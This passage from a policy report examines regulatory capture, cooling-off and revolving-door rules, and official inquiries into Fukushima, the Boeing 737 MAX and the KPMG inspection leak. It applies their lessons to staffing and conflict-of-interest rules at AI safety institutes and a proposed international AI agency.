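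The rule's effect depends on which offices count as promoting nuclear power. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the authority settled its policy for applying the rule only in September 2015, three years after it opened. The rule also leaves other links in place. In a statement on a breach of job-seeking rules, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2017) described a researcher on a two-year secondment from a government research institute. During the secondment, the institute told the researcher to apply for a better post there, and the researcher did. The authority blamed the institute for giving the instruction early, cautioned the researcher and promised to supervise such exchanges more closely. Nobody suggested that the researcher had done the institute any favours. But people on secondment depend on their home employer for promotion, and the no-return rule does not change that if the employer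 is outside the ministries.

The most serious criticism concerns the operating lives of reactors. After Fukushima, Japan put a 40-year limit, with extensions as the exception, into the law the regulator enforces. In August 2022 the prime minister asked for ways to run reactors longer. Officially, the authority's chairman asked on 28 September to hear from the energy ministry's agency, and on 5 October the commissioners told their staff to start work. *Analysis of the Secretariat's Advance Work on Extending Operating Periods* (2022), by Hajime Matsukubo of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, compares this account with a whistleblower's documents, which indicate that the secretariat had begun earlier. Matsukubo's timeline includes extra postings for three officials. The commissioners accepted that the limit would move into the electricity business law,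 which is administered by the ministry in charge of promoting nuclear power.

The no-return rule did nothing to prevent or reveal the advance talks about a change in the law, because it restricts transfers between the two government bodies, not meetings. The talks are not proof of capture, since officials often prepare options before their superiors ask for them.

Kanna Mitsuta of Friends of the Earth Japan argues in *Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation* (2026) that the regulator now favours the industry more generally. She says that it meets operators and their trade association repeatedly but never meets critical experts or citizens' groups. She also cites a group suing over old reactors, which says that the regulator did not check the original data on radiation damage to a reactor vessel at Takahama. Her organisation campaigns against nuclear power, and the regulator would presumably say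 that safety reviews require it to meet operators. But the reliance on operators' data that she criticises can continue under even the strictest rules on staff moves.

In June 2023 a committee of the ruling party published *Proposals on Strengthening Nuclear Safety Regulation and Disaster Preparedness*, which called for more staff exchange with industry and better pay so that the regulator could secure enough people. The committee also wanted faster reviews, so recruitment was not its only reason. It did not explain how the regulator should keep its distance from the companies whose staff it borrowed.

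### Rules that changed in 2025 and 2026

The American bans described above are in statutes and lasted through several changes of government. The stricter pledges that presidents have added for their political appointees by executive order have been less stable. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes pledges by Barack Obama in 2009, Donald Trump in 2017 and Joe Biden in 2021, each with a different emphasis. Trump's 2017 order broadened the bans on later jobs but narrowed internal oversight. He revoked Biden's pledge on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

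In October 2025 the British government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which former ministers and senior civil servants had to consult about new jobs. Critics had long called it toothless because it could not enforce its advice. The government divided its work between the Civil Service Commission, for officials, and the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, for ministers. If an AI agency's Director-General could set the staff's cooling-off rules by internal order, a later Director-General could relax them as easily. A government that wanted a less strict agency might find relaxing these rules simpler than changing a training threshold.

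### Measured effects

Researchers have measured the effects of cooling-off laws mainly by studying either regulators' decisions or who becomes a regulator and what they do to avoid the ban.

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) examines the commissions that regulate electricity companies in American states. States began restricting commissioners' later jobs in different years, so Law and Long could use the timing to estimate the effect on prices. They found that the restrictions lowered prices for industrial customers only temporarily, and concluded that the laws "do not do much", at least for electricity prices. But price is an incomplete measure of leniency, because a commission must eventually let prices follow a company's costs, whatever jobs its members hope for, and it could favour the company in other ways.

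*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws were less likely to move to private companies after leaving office, as the laws intended. They also had less expertise and served shorter terms. This comparison between states cannot show that the laws caused all of these differences. A state that distrusted its electricity companies might both pass such a law and appoint commissioners from outside the industry.

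Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that some federal officials avoid the one-year ban on contact by earning slightly less than the salary at which it begins, $172,400 in 2021. In payroll records of 22 million federal employees, they found salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They estimate that 49% of staff in these agencies respond to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 a year in pay. They inferred this from the distribution of salaries, not from a count of officials who turned down a rise.

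The SEC offers a good test because it was exempt from the ban until 2013, and salaries there clustered below the line only after the exemption ended. Across the agencies, people in the cluster had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, then accepted fewer promotions as they neared the line. They were also more likely to leave government and, if they left, to become lobbyists. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same pattern in Congress, where salaries clustered below the threshold after a 2007 law barred staff paid at least 75% of a member's salary from contacting their former employers for a year.

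When the SEC's exemption ended, the ban began to apply to SEC lawyers above the salary line, and they increased their enforcement work. This supports the quid pro quo hypothesis, since the ban made these lawyers less useful to defence firms and so gave them less reason to please one. Under the schooling hypothesis, they should have worked less hard because their future jobs had become less valuable. The result is hard to reconcile with the finding by deHaan and colleagues that SEC lawyers who joined specialist defence firms had been tougher in office. However, deHaan and colleagues compared people who chose different careers, while this comparison follows a rule change that the lawyers did not choose.

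Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that agencies with clustered salaries issued fewer rules and demanded less paperwork from companies. That evidence is weaker because agencies differ in many other ways. Those with clustered salaries, for example, were also more independent and attracted more lobbying.

A pay threshold would be a poor trigger for a cooling-off ban at an AI agency. The agency would probably pay scarce specialists well, but some could accept a lower grade to avoid the ban, leaving the agency with fewer senior staff. A ban based on duties, like the one for bank examiners, is harder to avoid, though a specialist could still try to leave a sensitive post a few months before resigning.

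### Recruitment and pay during the wait

The main objection to cooling-off rules is that they leave agencies with fewer and weaker recruits. People may accept a modest public salary because they expect a well-paid industry job later. De Chiara and Schwarz caution that an agency that removes this prospect may have to pay more. Removing it would also stop some skilled people from taking their knowledge to industry, where it might do some good.

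Section 207 partly addresses this objection. At an agency's request, the Office of Government Ethics can waive the one-year ban for a position if the ban would make it unduly hard to recruit qualified people and the waiver would not create a risk of undue influence. An AI agency with few qualified applicants could claim this difficulty for almost any technical post, and developers would gain most from waivers for those posts.

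Data on American state legislators give more direct evidence of the drawbacks. By March 2025, 39 states had restricted what politicians could do after leaving office, according to research summarised by the Cato Institute. The research found that after states passed such laws, legislators' chance of registering as lobbyists within two years fell by 5.4 percentage points, from 9.4%. The number of new candidates also fell by an average of 0.14, from 0.92, and sitting legislators became 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election.

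An agency might welcome the last of these effects, since it would keep experienced inspectors for longer. A similar drop in new candidates among AI specialists would be a serious loss, and worse if the best ones were the first to stay away. But an engineer deciding whether to become an inspector has different options from a person deciding whether to run for office.

For federal employees, the estimated effect on recruitment is tiny. In a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues built from their pay data, extending the contact ban from one year to two reduces leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing the ban increases leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. *Closing the Revolving Door*, Drexel LeBow's summary of the same research, puts those increases at almost 3% and 0.07%, so the sizes are uncertain even within one project.

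These small numbers partly reflect a weak rule, which limits only contact, applies only to well-paid staff and is easy to avoid by staying under the pay threshold. They do not show that a ban on taking any industry job would deter equally few people. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that stronger internal governance may work better than longer bans. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post recommends limits that vary with the agency a person leaves and the role they take in industry, rather than a single rule for everyone. An AI agency could, for example, bar an inspector from joining a company she had inspected but let her teach at a university or audit data centres for someone else.

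The usual reply to the recruitment objection is to pay people while they wait. The ECB's employment terms, for example, provide an allowance for former staff whom a cooling-off period leaves without work. In the earlier example with invented figures, a one-year wait reduced the value of the inspector's possible industry job by $600,000, from $3 million to $2.4 million. If an applicant thinks she has a 10% chance of getting such a job, the wait makes the inspector's post worth $60,000 less to her. If the agency pays her a salary of $200,000 during the wait, that loss falls to $40,000.

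The payment slightly increases the temptation to be lenient. With the salary, the industry job is worth $2.6 million, so letting an irregularity pass would gain the inspector $260,000 instead of $240,000. Deterring her would then take a 26% chance of a back-check, up from 24%. The agency could avoid this by paying the same allowance to everyone who leaves, whether or not a developer has offered them a job. That would cost more, and some of the money would go to people who had never intended to work in industry.

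An allowance compensates for lost income but does little about lost skill. Training methods change quickly, so a specialist who stays out of the field for two years may be worth much less to any employer. The wait protects the agency for the same reason, since a developer gains less from knowledge that is two years old. A longer ban therefore protects the agency better but does more harm to its recruits' careers. During a halt this trade-off might be easier, because frontier methods would change more slowly and developers would have fewer jobs to offer. But an inspector's knowledge of how the agency chose its targets would also stay useful for longer, so a one-year wait might protect less than it does in banking.

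## Official inquiries into three regulatory failures

Cooling-off rules restrict people who leave a regulator, but a company can influence an agency without hiring anyone from it. Official inquiries can reveal how companies gain this influence, because investigators with legal powers read e-mails and minutes that economists rarely see. Inquiries into the Fukushima nuclear accident, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and a leak of secret inspection plans to the accounting firm KPMG each found a different kind of close relationship between regulator and industry. Japan's nuclear regulators depended on the power companies' knowledge. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of its checking. KPMG hired inspectors from its own regulator, who brought confidential information with them.

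### Negotiated safety standards in Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Many bodies investigated the accident, each from its own perspective (10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, 2026). The Japanese parliament set up NAIIC (2012), the first independent commission in its history. It had about six months, interviewed more than 1,100 people and could legally demand documents.

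In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote Japan's safety guidelines, considered whether plants should be able to survive a long loss of all electric power, the failure that later destroyed the Fukushima reactors. NAIIC found that the safety commission told the power companies they need not plan for one, because it was unlikely and other protections existed. The safety commission then asked the companies to write the justification for this decision. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which supervised the plants, did not respond to several requests from NAIIC for this information, and NAIIC obtained it only by using its legal powers.

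Companies could also delay complying with a standard after it was adopted. In 2006 the safety commission tightened its earthquake guidelines, and NISA told the companies to check their existing reactors against them. TEPCO's final report was due in June 2009, but the company moved the date to January 2016 in its internal schedule. NISA knew that the plant needed strengthening but left the timing to TEPCO. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had done none of the required work on the three reactors that melted down. NISA had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cut off all power, but it gave TEPCO no specific instructions.

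NAIIC concluded that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to "regulatory capture" and the postponement of rules. The companies negotiated through their trade federation and had good reason to prolong the talks, since new rules would interrupt plant operations and might help opponents who were suing to close the plants. Stricter rules would also have embarrassed the regulators, who had committed themselves to the claim that Japanese plants were safe. A regulator that asks a company to write the reasons for the regulator's decision is also unlikely to notice when those reasons are weak.

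Later evidence moved some of the blame to TEPCO's managers. According to Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* (2026), a criminal investigation and trials revealed that they had put off tsunami protection. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The managers responded by asking an engineering society to study the calculation method. TEPCO gave NISA the figure only four days before the accident. Japanese courts nevertheless acquitted the executives of criminal negligence.

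The engineers had started from a government earthquake forecast published in 2002, so NISA could have made a similar calculation with the right specialists. NISA's dependence on TEPCO therefore made the managers' silence much more damaging. But an inspector needed no special training to see that TEPCO's emergency plan was inadequate. It provided for one stretcher, a satellite phone and 50 protective suits, according to Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*.

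Other explanations account for part of the failure. Japanese law gave NISA no clear power to make an existing plant meet a new standard, which helps explain why it relied on voluntary action. A parallel government inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, might have tested this explanation, but it decided against forming a team on legal regulation because it judged that its three existing teams covered the necessary ground. Politics also mattered, because NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) identifies weak safety culture as an important contributing factor. Weak safety culture is difficult to separate from capture when the regulator and the company share it.

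A ban on joining power companies would not have changed the outcome much, since the safety commission could ask the companies for a justification without anyone changing jobs. Japan's later no-return rule, which stops nuclear regulators from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power, would have weakened the political link but given NISA no extra engineers. A legal deadline for old plants to meet new standards would have prevented the delay most directly, if the regulator could judge whether a plant complied. Publishing records of every meeting with the companies would have made it hard to ask them quietly for a justification.

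Outside review might also have helped. The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed Japan's regulatory system in 2007, but the review was limited in scope and the government did not apply for the usual follow-up. In Sweden, after an inadequate review, the head of the nuclear regulator had outsiders examine the agency's ability to do such reviews and then acted on their advice. An AI agency could have outsiders examine how it approves training techniques, though it might struggle to find any who had never worked for a developer.

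### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's plane

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that aircraft are safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose, paid and managed the employees who represented the FAA within the company and were supposed to judge its aircraft as the FAA would. This gave the FAA access to expertise it lacked, but the employees' pay and promotion depended on the company whose work they were checking.

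The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people, and another in Ethiopia less than five months later killed 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the result of an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. The staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records, held public hearings and heard from whistleblowers.

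In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines sat further forward on the wing and could tilt the nose up in some manoeuvres. The House committee traced how information about MCAS did not reach the officials who needed it.

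In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that airline pilots would respond within about four seconds, and did not tell the FAA about the test. In June 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training, so they decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an older system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

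MCAS originally worked only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far and made it depend on a single sensor measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow. Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In the spring of 2016, at Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

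By then the FAA had delegated most of the plane's certification plans to Boeing, including the review of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. It granted the certificate on 8 March 2017, according to the committee's preliminary findings in *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). No FAA engineer had assessed the final version of MCAS as a whole, and many pilots first heard of it after the Indonesian crash.

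The committee's explanation included production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and "conflicted representation", its term for the position of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A 2019 review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had been more favourable to delegation. It found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of these employees, but held that delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays sufficiently involved. In this case the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

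Deception by Boeing is the main rival explanation. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) summarises the committee's conclusions as engineering failures, deception by the company and significant errors in oversight. A company that conceals a test result could mislead the FAA's own engineers too. But delegation was supposed to protect against this by placing people with a duty to the FAA where they could see the company's work. Some of them knew about MCAS, and the arrangement gave them little reason to speak up.

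Commercial pressure also contributed. Airbus was selling a competing plane, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports whistleblower evidence that employees throughout the MAX programme felt schedule pressure. Congress had encouraged delegation in several laws, and the FAA could not have replaced the representatives without many more engineers.

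Delegation does not explain why the FAA let the planes keep flying after the first crash. By then it knew what MCAS did, and one of its own analyses estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It only warned pilots while Boeing worked on new software. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. Having more FAA engineers would not have helped with these overrulings unless managers had to give written reasons for them.

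A duty to report every change in a safety-critical function to the FAA, with penalties for omissions, would have come closest to stopping MCAS. A cooling-off rule would not have stopped it, because the people involved already worked for Boeing. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose such information, gave the FAA a say over each manufacturer employee who represents the agency, and banned interference with those employees' work. A company determined to hide a change could still break the disclosure rule, so the FAA would also need to examine some finished systems itself.

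Neither draft treaty lets developers' employees approve their own company's training runs. An AI agency short of reviewers might still come to allow this in practice, for example by accepting a developer's summary of its code. A developer could also submit a harmless plan, obtain permission and then change the training method, as Boeing changed MCAS after its first assessment. The on-site inspectors that Scher and colleagues propose would have to compare the code that runs with the code they approved.

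### The inspection lists that reached KPMG

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, audits companies listed on American stock exchanges. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of these audits and keeps the list secret until it notifies the firm. The fullest account of how the list leaked to KPMG is the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order that settled the case against the firm. KPMG admitted the facts in the order, many of which come from internal e-mails.

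The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected for 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG wanted better results and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits chosen for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them.

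Over lunch on Sweet's first day, David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, asked him whether a particular bank was on the list. Sweet testified that Middendorf told him the next day to remember who paid him. Sweet was a cooperating witness who had pleaded guilty, so he had some reason to blame his superiors, but the e-mails support much of his account. Within days of starting, he sent the full list to his manager, Thomas Whittle, who forwarded it to Middendorf with a note calling it "very sensitive".

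The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked almost all the relevant audit files against editing, but the firm used the list to prepare partners for inspectors' questions. KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose in 2016, and Sweet passed on what he knew about the selection process.

Sweet was meanwhile urging KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector. While still at the board, she sent him a confidential document and told him of a cancelled inspection. KPMG offered her a job in July 2015. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB inspector, learned that he had not been promoted. Later that month he called Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect.

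KPMG received this list while the audit files were still open. Audit standards allow firms 45 days after an audit report to assemble the final file, and KPMG used that time to review and revise the papers for seven of the banks. To disguise the purpose of the review, a partner told colleagues that the firm was reviewing all 35 banks in an existing quality programme.

KPMG's inspection results improved sharply in 2016, when the PCAOB had no comments on how the firm had audited the banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a persistent weakness. The board was so impressed by two of the audits that it wanted to learn what had made them good. After the leak came to light, it inspected the audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

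If each of the seven revised audits had also had a 60% chance of a deficiency, the chance that all seven would pass would have been 0.4⁷, or about one in 600. The comparison is rough, since the replacement banks may have been harder to audit, but it suggests how much the warning helped. The damage can also be measured better here than for Fukushima or Boeing, because the board could repeat the inspections without the leak.

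In February 2017 Wada passed on what appeared to be the final list for that year, with 47 companies on it. Middendorf thought it "too good not to use". This time the audits were still under way, so the firm could have changed much more. Sweet warned one partner, who became suspicious. The matter reached the firm's management, and KPMG reported it to the PCAOB.

Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and another partner, David Britt, pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud and acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free on bail while they appealed. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The penalty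 also covered widespread cheating by KPMG auditors on internal training exams.

The convictions were eventually thrown out. Wire fraud requires the theft of money or property, and courts held in later cases that a regulator's confidential plans are not property if their only value lies in regulating. Prosecutors conceded the point in July 2023, in a filing that begins with the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*. The appeals court sent the case back for dismissal that December (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*, 2023), and a judge also threw out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Law.

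No criminal conviction for the leak still stands, but the regulators' own penalties do. PCAOB (2022) announced a $100,000 fine for Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, for failing to supervise the people involved. JD Supra reports that he learned of the leak in March 2016 and at first did nothing. An AI agency whose list of inspection sites leaked could face the same legal gap, unless its member states had made the disclosure itself a crime.

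Other explanations are weaker here than at Fukushima or Boeing. The SEC had sharply criticised KPMG's audits, which explains why the firm wanted better results, but other firms face inspectors without stealing their plans. Wada's anger over the promotion was a personal motive. The exam cheating suggests KPMG's culture was poor before anyone from the PCAOB arrived, and a firm with better ethics might have sent Sweet's files back.

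A one-year ban on joining an inspected firm would have stopped Sweet from starting in May 2015, and his list would have been out of date by the time he arrived. The federal bans on contacting former colleagues did not apply, because the PCAOB is legally a private corporation, and they would not have prevented the transfer of files Sweet already had. Wada leaked the lists while he still worked for the board, so a one-year ban could have stopped him only by keeping Sweet and Holder out of the firm.

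Limits on access would have worked better against Wada, who was inspecting another audit firm at the time and had no obvious need for KPMG's list. The PCAOB could also have blocked the copying of files to personal drives. KPMG has since begun locking its electronic files within two business days of an audit report so that staff cannot revise the papers afterward. An AI developer's training records would need similar protection, such as a daily copy held by the agency, because even a well-guarded list of sites may leak.

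### Cases that inquiries never examine

The main weakness of inquiries as evidence is that governments order them after something goes wrong. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades before the 737 MAX, including on many aircraft with good safety records, but no comparable inquiry examined why those certifications had worked. The Boeing case therefore can't show whether delegation makes an accident much more likely or only slightly more likely.

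Inquiries held only after disasters can make dependence on industry look like a cause when it is not. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 out of 50 regulators depend heavily on industry's knowledge, and that disasters strike three of the 50 at random. The chance that all three are dependent regulators is about 50%, even though dependence did nothing to cause the disasters. In that case, three inquiries would find three dependent regulators, and each would probably name dependence as a cause.

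Brookings reports that the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found 24 instances in which plants had failed to report defective equipment. The commission had imposed no penalties for such failures in eight years, and it had let a containment system in New York leak for 15 years. No American reactor melted down in those years, but if one had, an inquiry would surely have presented these facts as causes. Lax regulation can therefore last a long time without a disaster. This does not show that it is safe, because severe accidents are rare even under poor regulation.

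Hindsight also distorts inquiries. Investigators know which warning turned out to be right, so they look for it and ask why nobody acted. In 2008, the calculation of a 15.7-metre wave was one of many estimates TEPCO's managers had, and they faced other demands on their budget. Their delay was still hard to defend, given what a flood would do to the plant, but the right decision was less obvious then than it later seemed in court.

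Each inquiry was also conducted for or by a body with an interest in the result. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, Prime Minister Kan Naoto promised that the government's committee would be independent of the existing nuclear administration, but the government was still investigating its own ministries' failure. NAIIC reported to a parliament that had supported nuclear power for decades. The House committee was part of the Congress that had expanded delegation. Republican members called its report "partisan", though the international experts had already reached similar conclusions about the FAA's limited grasp of MCAS. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, described KPMG's misconduct in detail in its order but said little about how an inspector assigned to another firm could obtain KPMG's list.

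These weaknesses matter most for estimating how often closeness to industry leads to failure. They matter less for showing that it can, because a safety commission's request for a justification, or an e-mail with a stolen list attached, is direct evidence of how influence worked in one place. Statistical studies usually lack such detail. The three cases are therefore more useful for designing safeguards than for predicting how likely an AI agency is to be captured.

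Official inquiries also cover only the cases of capture that someone discovers. The PCAOB did not detect the KPMG leak, and the revised audits made its inspections appear to be working. If the partner whom Sweet warned in 2017 had not reported her suspicions, the board would have published the 2016 results as a sharp improvement, and no one would have had a reason to investigate.

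## Where AI regulators and institutes get their staff and technical knowledge

The main early AI bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government's testing centre and the European Union's AI Office. The AI Office can fine developers, while the other two mostly test models that companies choose to hand over. No official inquiry has yet examined an AI regulator as closely as Japan's parliament examined the country's nuclear regulators. Most of what outsiders know about these bodies comes from news reports, company statements, campaign groups and a few academic studies. These sources describe many ways industry could influence the bodies, but nobody has yet shown that one of them changed a decision about a model to suit a developer.

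### Budgets and recruits

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

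If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), the centre's $10 million budget pays for 40 of them and leaves nothing for computing. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for makers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company that met the research threshold would spend more than a hundred times the centre's budget on AI research alone.

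The British and American institutes both recruited from developers early on. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led OpenAI's research on making language models follow human intentions. The British institute has advertised its most senior technical posts at about £145,000 a year, with roughly half paid as an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. The European Commission's AI Office hires many of its specialists on temporary contracts at the EU's standard pay grades.

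People with this background know what developers know, which is why the institutes wanted them. Outsiders also have no settled set of methods to learn instead. Andrew Strait, who recently left the British institute, told the Associated Press that no universal standards exist for testing the safety and security of AI systems. Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), makes a similar point. Older tests checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Without an agreed method, an agency has to invent or borrow one, and developers have the most practice at testing.

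By July 2026 the American centre had also lost three heads in about a year, and in November it still had no permanent one. It had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the centre had published assessments of Chinese models, including one from DeepSeek, but had revealed little about its methods. Withholding reports on American models would suit American developers, though a government preoccupied with competition from China might have made the same choice without hearing from them.

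OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company hoping to weaken its examiner would be unlikely to do that, unless it expected to have more influence over a government centre than over the alternatives. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the centre, is less favourable in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). He says the companies are mostly not asking for more oversight by the government body equipped to provide it, and want to set their own terms for audits and choose particular evaluators.

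Two former officials told the Associated Press that in autumn 2026 the White House asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen at once, because a body with $10 million a year and no permanent head has little bargaining power.

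### Shares and former employers

American ethics rules already deal with some of the conflicts of interest that recruits from developers bring. Section 208, the criminal provision on officials negotiating for a job, also bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. Regulations exempt small holdings in listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list their shares in September 2026, so a recruit who owned shares in either company would have had to sell them, recuse themselves or obtain a waiver.

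A weaker rule covers former employers. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of specific matters involving that company as a party, unless her agency decides that its need for her outweighs the concern about her impartiality. The rule does not cover general policy, so a new head of the testing centre who came from Anthropic would normally have to leave a test of Anthropic's model to others, but she could design the test that every developer's model had to pass.

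A one-year recusal is also short, since the loyalties that Kubic, Silva and Toynbee found among SEC accountants took several years to fade. An AI engineer who spent five years on one company's models might likewise overlook its mistakes long after her recusal ended.

Ian Hogarth, who in 2023 became the first chair of the taskforce that grew into the British institute, had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built the most general models or tools to make those models safe. The EU Staff Regulations bar AI Office officials from dealing with a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. The two-year review of later jobs also applies to them.

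### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the American centre, but he was out within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. Her outlet, The Daily Signal, had first reported that Burns would leave the centre, then corrected that. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes Burns as a serving director whom the administration pushed out after four days, and NDTV also reported that he left less than a week after taking office.

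Reports largely agree on why Burns left, but no official has confirmed the reason. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials demanded his resignation after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

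Hostility to one company is the explanation that fits these reports best. The decision could be defended as a sensible precaution against capture, since Burns would have supervised tests of his former employer's models. But none of these accounts mentions shares or a discussion of recusal, and none suggests that his time at OpenAI counted against him, as it should have if links to a developer had been the problem. Such hostility is closer to the state pressure that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is meant to resist than to the capture that conflict rules address.

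The centre also lost expertise as a result. Fall had a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of running government science, including the Energy Department's Office of Science, but Financial Express's account of his career mentions no work at an AI developer. He resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. Engineers considering leaving a developer for government will have noticed that a job they are offered can end after four days or never begin. An international agency could reduce that risk by writing down in advance which past employers disqualify a candidate and for how long, so that a government could not raise a new objection afterwards.

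Citing national security, the Commerce Department made Anthropic end foreign access to its two strongest models in June, during Fall's tenure. Financial Express cites a Politico report that Fall was behind talks with the company's senior executives about restoring access. Almost three weeks later, the commerce secretary lifted the restrictions, saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. An outsider would need the test results from before and after to judge whether the company had fixed a fault or only argued well, since the sequence of events would be the same in either case.

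### Officials who joined developers

More people have moved in the other direction, from the institutes to industry, including some who helped create them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute had signed a testing agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI the year before, so her move is the closest parallel to those of patent examiners who joined firms whose files they had handled. But the agreement gave the institute no power to reject a model, so she had few favours to grant, and no study has compared how the institute treated the two companies.

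Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister hosted the first AI Safety Summit and set up the taskforce behind the British institute, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* reports that Britain's committee on business appointments banned both men from lobbying for two years. Like the American limits on contact, these bans still allowed them to take the jobs. The article also lists George Osborne, who has joined OpenAI. He left the Treasury in 2016, long before anyone regulated AI models like OpenAI's, so he could not have favoured the company in office.

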